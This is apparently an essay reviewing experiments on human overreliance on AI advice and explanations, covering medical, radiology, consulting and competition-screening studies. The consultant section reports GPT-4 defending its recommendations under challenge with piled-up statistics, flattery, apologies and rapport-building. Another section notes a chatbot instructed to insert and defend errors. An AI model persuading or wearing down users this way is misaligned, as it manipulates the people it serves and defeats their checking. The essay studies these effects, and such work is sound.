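People tend to think more carefully when they expect to justify a decision. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which holding people accountable for accuracy made them rely less on automated aids and follow fewer recommendations that the evidence contradicted. The study was a favourable test of motivation because anyone who looked for that evidence could find it.

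An explanation might weaken this kind of motivation. If the AI system seems to have worked out the answer, the user may hold it responsible for the outcome and check less. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested this with 200 people who judged whether 12 used cars were each worth more or less than $15,000. Participants made a first judgment, saw an AI system's verdict and could then change their minds. The researchers altered some of the data so that the system was right only half the time. About half the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the verdict.

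Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the system seemed and how responsible they considered it for the outcome. Those who had seen explanations rated the system as more transparent. People who found it more transparent also trusted it more and assigned it more responsibility. Greater trust and greater assigned responsibility were each associated with more switches from a right answer to a wrong one.

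The evidence that explanations shift responsibility is weaker than this chain suggests. Only the explanations were randomly assigned, and seeing them correlated at just 0.10 with holding the system responsible and about the same with harmful switches. Both correlations fall short of the roughly 0.14 needed for statistical significance with 200 people. The other links connect ratings that people gave after finishing the task, so the order of events may be the reverse. Someone who has followed a system through 12 decisions has good reason to say afterwards that it was responsible for the outcome.

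Matschak and colleagues also report that transparency directly reduced harmful switches, but only after they adjust for trust and responsibility. Overall, people who found the system more transparent switched more often to both right and wrong answers, and the two associations were almost equal in size. That looks more like a greater readiness to accept advice than a change in how well people judged it.

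### Who checks a chatbot's answer

Motivated users can also look for evidence elsewhere. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions along with a chatbot's answers, three right and three wrong. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Most people checked either every time or never, with 82 visiting a website other than an AI tool on all six questions and 63 on none. They were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one, so nothing about the wrong answers seems to have prompted them to check. People who trusted chatbots were much less likely to visit such sites and more likely to ask the chatbot follow-up questions. The researchers treat this trust as existing before the task, but they measured it afterward, and finding errors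 may have lowered it. People in the sample also probably checked more often than people generally do, since many others dropped out when asked to install the extension.

Visiting more ordinary websites was unrelated to accuracy, even when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers had chosen wrong answers that were common in search results, so a search could easily seem to confirm them. For example, the chatbot might say that Asian elephants were the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror. Bottlenose dolphins did so earlier, but many websites name the elephants. Even a user motivated enough to search for every answer has little chance of finding this error. In the health-claims experiment by Maggie Liao and Sundar, trust fell only among people who clicked to verify, but the check they were offered was much more likely to expose the falsehood.

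Half of the participants used a warm chatbot, which gave the same answers as the neutral one but added emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!" When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with it (p = .03). The estimated effect for right answers was nearly as large (p = .057), although Yazan and colleagues emphasise the result for wrong ones. Warmth therefore seems to have made people more likely to agree in general, but its effect was smaller and not significant in the analysis of all answers together (p = .077).

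Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked. If it influences people by making checking seem unnecessary, the warm group should have checked less. The researchers think warmth mattered later, when people had to choose between conflicting sources. That would make warmth a cue that can sway people who are making an effort, but the study did not record what they thought about the conflict.

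### What heavy reliers do differently

For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people as they used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to include plausible errors and to defend them if anyone objected. They measured overreliance mainly by how many of these errors ended up in people's finished work.

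People with low overreliance tended to read the task before turning to the chatbot. In the ranking task, they read its answer and then ordered the items themselves, while heavy reliers went back to it for one item after another. In the travel task, heavy reliers copied and pasted five or six times a minute and rarely edited the text, while low reliers copied and pasted one to three times and often revised it.

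The results so far seem to fit the cue view, in which careless users accept errors and careful users remove them. But nine heavy reliers in the ranking task paused for a long time, then wrote and rewrote a follow-up question. People in this group asked, for example, why salt tablets would be useful and whether a suggestion made sense on the airless moon. They had noticed that something might be wrong, but they accepted the chatbot's answer when they asked about it. One heavy relier reported explaining a disagreement to the chatbot and coming away convinced.

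These people were evidently thinking about the content, and their doubts led them to ask the source of the error for more arguments. Nine people are too few to show much about how common this is. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred what people were thinking from their actions and brief accounts written afterwards. Frequent copying might reflect trust, boredom or the 15-minute limit on each task.

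### How a fluent explanation can end thinking early

The sufficiency principle suggests why a motivated reader might stop checking an explanation before she finds the flaw. Even if high stakes make her want a lot of confidence, a bad explanation may give her that confidence, and fluent prose may make this more likely.

Suppose the woman with the screening result wants to be 90% sure, and the explanation's four steps make her 92% sure. She stops without asking how many healthy people test positive. If the steps had been hard to follow, she might have reached only 85% and kept looking. On this account, higher stakes protect her only if they raise the confidence she wants above what the explanation can give her.

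To measure this, researchers would have to record how confident each person wants to be, track her actual confidence as she reads, and see whether she stops reading when she reaches the level she wanted. None of these experiments did so. The nearest evidence comes from one experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, in which people rated their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. Without stakes, average confidence was 30 among people without access to the model and 76 among those with access. With stakes, the averages were 38 and 74.

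Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough. In the heuristic-systematic model, that would mean people wanted less confidence. But the ratings are at least as consistent with people wanting as much confidence as before and getting it from the AI's answer. The researchers did not ask how sure people wanted to be. They also used short answers and did not vary their fluency, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a well-written explanation.

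*Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations and sources made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. They may have stopped thinking too early, but people also ask fewer questions when an explanation has properly answered them. An experiment could test which happened by leaving a necessary fact out of some explanations, such as how rare the disease is, and checking whether readers who want to be very sure still stop asking.

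## Whether expertise protects users

A statistician who read the chatbot's four steps would ask how rare the disease is and reject the 99%. The cue view and the argument view both predict that she will do better than most people. On the cue view, this is because she can examine the reasons and does so, while most users go by source and style. The argument view holds that most users do read the reasons and find them convincing, so her advantage is knowing the one fact that exposes the flaw. She may also already know that the answer is about 9%, see a different number and never read the steps.

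A lower error rate among experts is therefore hard to interpret. Comparing how experts respond to wrong answers with and without explanations is more informative. If they are finding faults in the reasons, they should reject a wrong answer more easily when it is badly argued than when it has no explanation.

### What expertise adds, and what it can cost

In Petty and Cacioppo's model, knowledge is part of a person's ability to think about a message. Experts should therefore respond more to arguments and less to cues, if they are motivated and have something to assess. The experienced audit managers relied on the source when the memo contained little else to judge.

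Knowledge can also make a wrong argument more convincing. A doctor might work at a specialist clinic where half of the people tested have the disease, so a positive result there means a 99% chance of illness. The chatbot's explanation matches what she has seen for years, and she can fill its gaps from memory, which a reader who had never seen a positive test could not do. But the woman with the screening result had no symptoms, unlike the doctor's patients.

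Experts may also be overconfident. In the heuristic-systematic model, people stop thinking once they are as confident as they want to be, and experts may start close to that point. They are then likely to keep their first impression, which helps when it is correct and the AI system contradicts it, but hurts when it is mistaken and the system agrees with it.

Microsoft researcher Lev Tankelevitch told Fast Company Middle East that people who notice an AI system's error may still lack the knowledge to correct it.

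Researchers measure expertise in at least three ways. They can test people's skill, go by their profession or affiliation, or ask them how much they know. These measures can give different results for the same person, since a senior doctor may be poor at a particular diagnosis and a student may feel familiar with a topic she has only read about in the news.

### Medical students and wrong diagnoses

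The most detailed evidence on tested skill comes from the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, in which 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. *AI Transparency Paradox*, an earlier draft of the paper, describes the design. The students were in their fourth to sixth year at a medical school in China. For each of 15 cases, they divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from GPT-4o and could then change their answer.

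Some students saw only the advice, and others also saw reasons for it, such as the patient's symptoms and test results. The payment rule rewarded students for reporting their true beliefs, and accurate answers also earned donations for patients. GPT-4o was right in 73% of cases. The table shows the average probability that students assigned to the correct diagnosis after seeing the advice.

| GPT-4o's advice | Without explanation | With explanation | Difference |
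|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| Wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

Explanations helped on average, by about 3.3 points, because the advice was usually right. To see how much students trusted it, Khanna and colleagues compared them with someone who follows Bayes' rule. Suppose she gives a diagnosis the probability p, and an AI system that is right with probability µ then recommends it. Her new probability should be

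pµ / [pµ + (1 − p)(1 − µ)/4]

The formula assumes that the system's errors fall evenly on the other four diagnoses. A student who has no idea starts with 20% on each diagnosis and should end at µ, 73% here. If she ends at 88%, she is treating the system as if it were right 88% of the time.

By this measure, students without explanations treated GPT-4o as about 84% accurate when it was right and 76% accurate when it was wrong. Explanations raised these figures to 88% and 79%. The two increases are similar, so explanations seem to have made students more willing to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong.

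Students on either route could have responded this way if the reasons for wrong diagnoses looked as good as those for right ones, as Khanna and colleagues suspect they did. They contrast their result with work by Graeber, Roth and Schesch, who found that explanations between people helped true answers spread more than false ones, largely because people gave richer explanations for correct answers.

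The draft also divides students by skill, measured by the probability they gave to correct diagnoses before any advice, and by confidence, measured by how far they concentrated their points on a few diagnoses. The next table shows the probability students gave to the correct diagnosis when GPT-4o was wrong.

| Students | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More skilled, more confident | 18.4% | 12.5% |
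| More skilled, less confident | 22.4% | 10.0% |
| Less skilled, more confident | 8.6% | 4.9% |
| Less skilled, less confident | 10.6% | 7.6% |

Skill gave some protection against a wrong answer given without an explanation. The more skilled students kept about twice as much probability on the correct diagnosis as the others, a lead of roughly 11 points. When the wrong answer came with an explanation, the lead shrank to about 5 points. Both skilled groups did worse with explanations, which suggests that they were not finding faults in the wrong reasons, since finding faults should have helped them resist.

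Khanna and colleagues emphasise the 12.4-point loss among skilled students with low confidence when GPT-4o was wrong. These students had good reason to be unsure, and a plausible explanation may have persuaded them of the wrong answer. When GPT-4o was right, they gained only 3.6 points from explanations. Weighting the two effects by how often GPT-4o was right and wrong gives a net loss of about 0.7 points, although the draft's table lists a gain of 1.0. Less skilled but confident students had a net gain of 9.9 points, because explanations led many of them to abandon wrong answers they had been confident in.

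But the evidence that skilled students suffer more is weak. In the draft's regression, the extra harm to skilled students was 9.3 points with a standard error of 6.3, which is not statistically significant. Less skilled students also started near 10%, so they could not fall as far. Because the researchers measured skill on the same 15 cases, a student who happened to get easy cases would look skilled.

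A further breakdown covers decisions in which the student's first choice was correct and GPT-4o's was wrong. Students gave the correct diagnosis a probability of 79.9% before the advice, 35.7% after a bare recommendation, and 21.3% after a recommendation with an explanation. The fall after a bare recommendation was therefore about three-quarters as large as the fall after one with an explanation.

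Some of this fall was reasonable. A student who assigns the correct diagnosis a probability of 80% and the other four 5% each should drop to about 54% on the correct one when a system with 73% accuracy recommends one of the others. But the average for students who had already found the right answer fell well below that. The obvious explanation is trust in the source, since a recommendation alone contains no argument. Adding explanations increased the fall by a further 14 points, though the experiment cannot show whether this was due to their content or their presence.

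### Doctors reading X-rays

In *Do as AI say*, radiologists and other physicians both did much worse with inaccurate advice, so their professional status did not protect them. A follow-up study tested explanations with 222 radiologists and physicians from internal and emergency medicine. All received correct advice about chest X-rays, and some also saw annotations on the images.

The annotations made the non-radiologists more accurate and raised their ratings of the advice. Neither effect was significant among radiologists, who could probably see the abnormality without help. But the advice's label still worked as a cue for radiologists, who were more confident in their diagnoses when it said the advice came from an AI rather than a human, although it did not significantly change their accuracy.

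The follow-up used only correct advice, so it does not show whether annotations would have led non-radiologists to make mistakes. It also analyzed only six cases, and its main statistical models do not test whether annotations affected the two groups differently.

An explanation can be wrong even when the advice is right. Morrison and colleagues studied this in an experiment with 136 people who were identifying birds. They varied whether the explanations were correct and how assertively they were worded, and compared people with different levels of skill. Both incorrect explanations and skill affected how people relied on the AI system.

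Later work applied the same distinction to medicine. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each analysed 80 chest X-rays. An AI system gave them text explanations, visual explanations, both or neither, and some of its answers and explanations were wrong. Text explanations led participants to rely too much on the system.

An inaccurate explanation made people perform worse when the system's answer was correct, and a correct explanation misled them into agreeing with the system when its answer was wrong.

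These doctors and students seem to have checked the content of the explanations, probably against the image, since people who responded only to the presence of an explanation would have treated accurate and inaccurate ones alike. They seem to have taken an accurate description as evidence for the diagnosis. The chatbot's four steps could mislead a knowledgeable reader in the same way, because every premise is true. A reader who can confirm that the test is 99% accurate has more reason to trust the steps than one who cannot, unless she also sees that the conclusion does not follow.

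The physicians who used three formats of model output in radiology cases showed the opposite pattern, following wrong diagnoses less often when the explanation was correct. The two experiments may have used different definitions of a correct explanation. An accurate list of what is visible in an X-ray can support a wrong diagnosis, while sound medical reasoning about the case may contradict that diagnosis.

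### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

Experts can accept or reject an AI system's answer, or ask the system to defend it. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo and colleagues, examines what happened when consultants at Boston Consulting Group asked for such a defense.

*How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* (Walsh) reports that 72 consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, so the 72 were probably those who tried to check GPT-4's output.

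When consultants asked for justification or objected, GPT-4 usually defended its recommendation, first by adding statistics and analysis that supported it. If the consultants persisted, it produced apologies, flattery and assurances without changing its conclusion. Further challenges led to a wider mix of claims about credibility, logical arguments and attempts to build rapport.

In this setting, ability could work against the expert. A consultant who spots a weak assumption and asks about it receives a longer case for the same recommendation, with more figures to check. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* warns that so much unrequested data could overwhelm consultants and lead them to override their expert judgement. Something similar happened in Liu and colleagues' experiment to a participant who relied heavily on the chatbot but disagreed with it.

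But Walsh mainly describes GPT-4's replies, and does not report how often consultants gave up a correct view or compare them with people who lacked their training. Randazzo says that a person may be persuaded or "just simply beaten down enough" to accept the output. Someone who gives in from fatigue may accept an answer without believing it, so even a high acceptance rate would not show that the arguments had persuaded people.

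The critic Stephen Downes points out that the model was OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023, and doubts that the business case had a correct answer. If it had none, GPT-4 was not necessarily wrong to defend its recommendation, and consultants who accepted it were not necessarily relying too much on the model. The study provides stronger evidence against checking a chatbot's answers by questioning it than against the idea that expertise protects people.

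### Screening entries to a competition

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, compared experts and non-experts on the same professional task. In a field experiment with MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises, 228 people decided which of 48 entries to a health competition should advance to the next round. The 72 experts were MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates. The other 156 were students or recent graduates, mostly business undergraduates.

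Each person screened some entries under two of three conditions: without AI, with GPT-4's recommendations, or with its recommendations and explanations. The table shows how often screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Without AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the entry | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject the entry | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
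| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Here, too, most of the effect came from the recommendation alone. Explanations mattered mainly when GPT-4 rejected an entry on a subjective criterion, such as whether it was good enough to send to an outside reviewer. Screeners followed those recommendations 12 percentage points more often when they saw an explanation. Explanations made no significant difference on objective criteria, such as whether the project had reached the prototype stage. Screeners could check those criteria in the application but had no comparable way to check a judgement about quality.

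Lane and colleagues found the same effects among experts and non-experts. However, they defined expertise by affiliation with MIT Solve, so the result concerns professional status rather than tested skill.

The task also gave experts little chance to use what they knew. A timer allowed two and a half minutes per entry, and GPT-4's explanations were about 200 words long for each of five criteria. Most people would need longer just to read the explanations. Time pressure reduces ability in Petty and Cacioppo's model, so experts might have done better with more time. Screeners spent about as long on each entry with explanations as without them, which suggests that any time they spent on the explanations left less for the application.

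The researchers recorded mouse clicks for most screeners. When GPT-4 rejected an entry on objective criteria, people who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had an explanation. Closer scrutiny may have exposed GPT-4's mistakes. But Lane and colleagues acknowledge that people who already disagreed may also have clicked more to find support for their view.

Many of GPT-4's recommendations may have been good, so agreeing with them was not necessarily overreliance. A later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports on the quality of 3,002 decisions. AI recommendations improved on unaided screening, with or without explanations. People complied more when the recommendations came with explanations, but their decisions were no better than with recommendations alone.

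*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer, less favourable analysis. Recommendations improved decisions only when they came without explanations. Screeners who saw explanations rejected more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced, and they overruled GPT-4 less often when it was wrong. Wright calls all 228 participants experienced evaluators, although 113 were undergraduates on a business course.

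The researchers conclude that persuasive text replaced independent checking. In the 2025 version, they link agreement to the explanations' persuasiveness and consistency across criteria, and suggest that people used coherence as a heuristic. But a screener has to take in some of the content to notice that several explanations fit together, and coherence is a reasonable thing to look for in an argument, so the finding fits either the central or the peripheral route. It would favour the peripheral route more clearly if coherent but irrelevant explanations had produced just as much agreement.

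### Students and chemistry

Perceived knowledge may affect how willing people are to change their minds, whether or not it makes them more accurate. In *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making for Topics Requiring Expertise*, Li, Chen and Demartini (2026) studied 30 university students, half of them from chemical or environmental engineering. The students gave opinions on four issues that called for some knowledge of chemistry, including a chemical leak in Ohio, and four that did not, including a ban on TikTok.

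For each issue, students read five texts, some written by AI and some by people, and could then change their opinion. They had another chance to change it after seeing each text labeled as AI or human. The researchers had swapped these labels for half of the issues.

Students who felt more familiar with an issue were less likely to change their opinion (p = .013). Li and colleagues also conclude that students changed their minds less on issues requiring chemistry, but neither the type of issue nor the students' field appears among the significant predictors in their model. With only 30 students, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of training.

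Li and colleagues use the elaboration likelihood model to suggest that familiarity, personal relevance and subject knowledge encourage people to take the central route. Their interviews give this some support. Doctoral students from the relevant fields concentrated on the chemistry in the texts, while students without that background struggled with the material and sometimes decided without fully understanding it.

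The experiment did not vary the strength of the arguments, though, so it cannot show that the chemistry students responded more to good ones. Their opinions may also have been stable simply because they already had positions on the issues, which a person can keep without examining new evidence. In the interviews, 86% of participants were less likely to change their opinion if they had already heard of an issue and taken a position on it.

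People who keep their opinion may still be making an error. The researchers had fact-checked every text, so students who ignored the texts missed accurate information. In the experiment by Danry and colleagues, people who afterwards claimed more knowledge tended to be misled more by deceptive explanations.

### Which expertise matters, and for what

Tested skill has the clearest link to catching wrong answers, but much of its benefit seems to come from having the right answer in mind beforehand. After a wrong recommendation with no explanation, the medical students gave the correct diagnosis 35.7% of the time if their first diagnosis had been correct, but only 4.9% of the time if it had been wrong. Adding an explanation lowered both figures. There is no sign that the students used their knowledge to treat bad reasons as grounds for doubting the advice.

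Professional status is a less reliable guide. It can reduce the need for an explanation, as it probably did for radiologists looking at annotations, but MIT Solve's experts responded no differently from students. In one experiment, self-rated knowledge predicted how firmly people kept their opinions, but no study here shows that it helps them reject wrong answers.

Most of these results are error rates or rates of agreement, which provide little evidence about the route by which people were persuaded. Comparisons between advice with and without explanations are somewhat more informative. They show that a verdict alone can strongly influence knowledgeable people, and that reasons can add to its effect. *Fool Me Once?* provides further evidence because its explanations and answers could be wrong independently, and participants responded to the content of the explanations.

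The most informative experts to study would be those who do not know the answer in advance but could recognise a flaw in the argument. A statistician cannot work out the woman's chance of disease without knowing how common the disease is, but can still see that the four steps do not establish 99%. Her expertise would have protected her if she rejected the steps both from a well-known hospital's system and from a student's hobby project. If she rejected them only from the student's project, her expertise would have failed because of the source.
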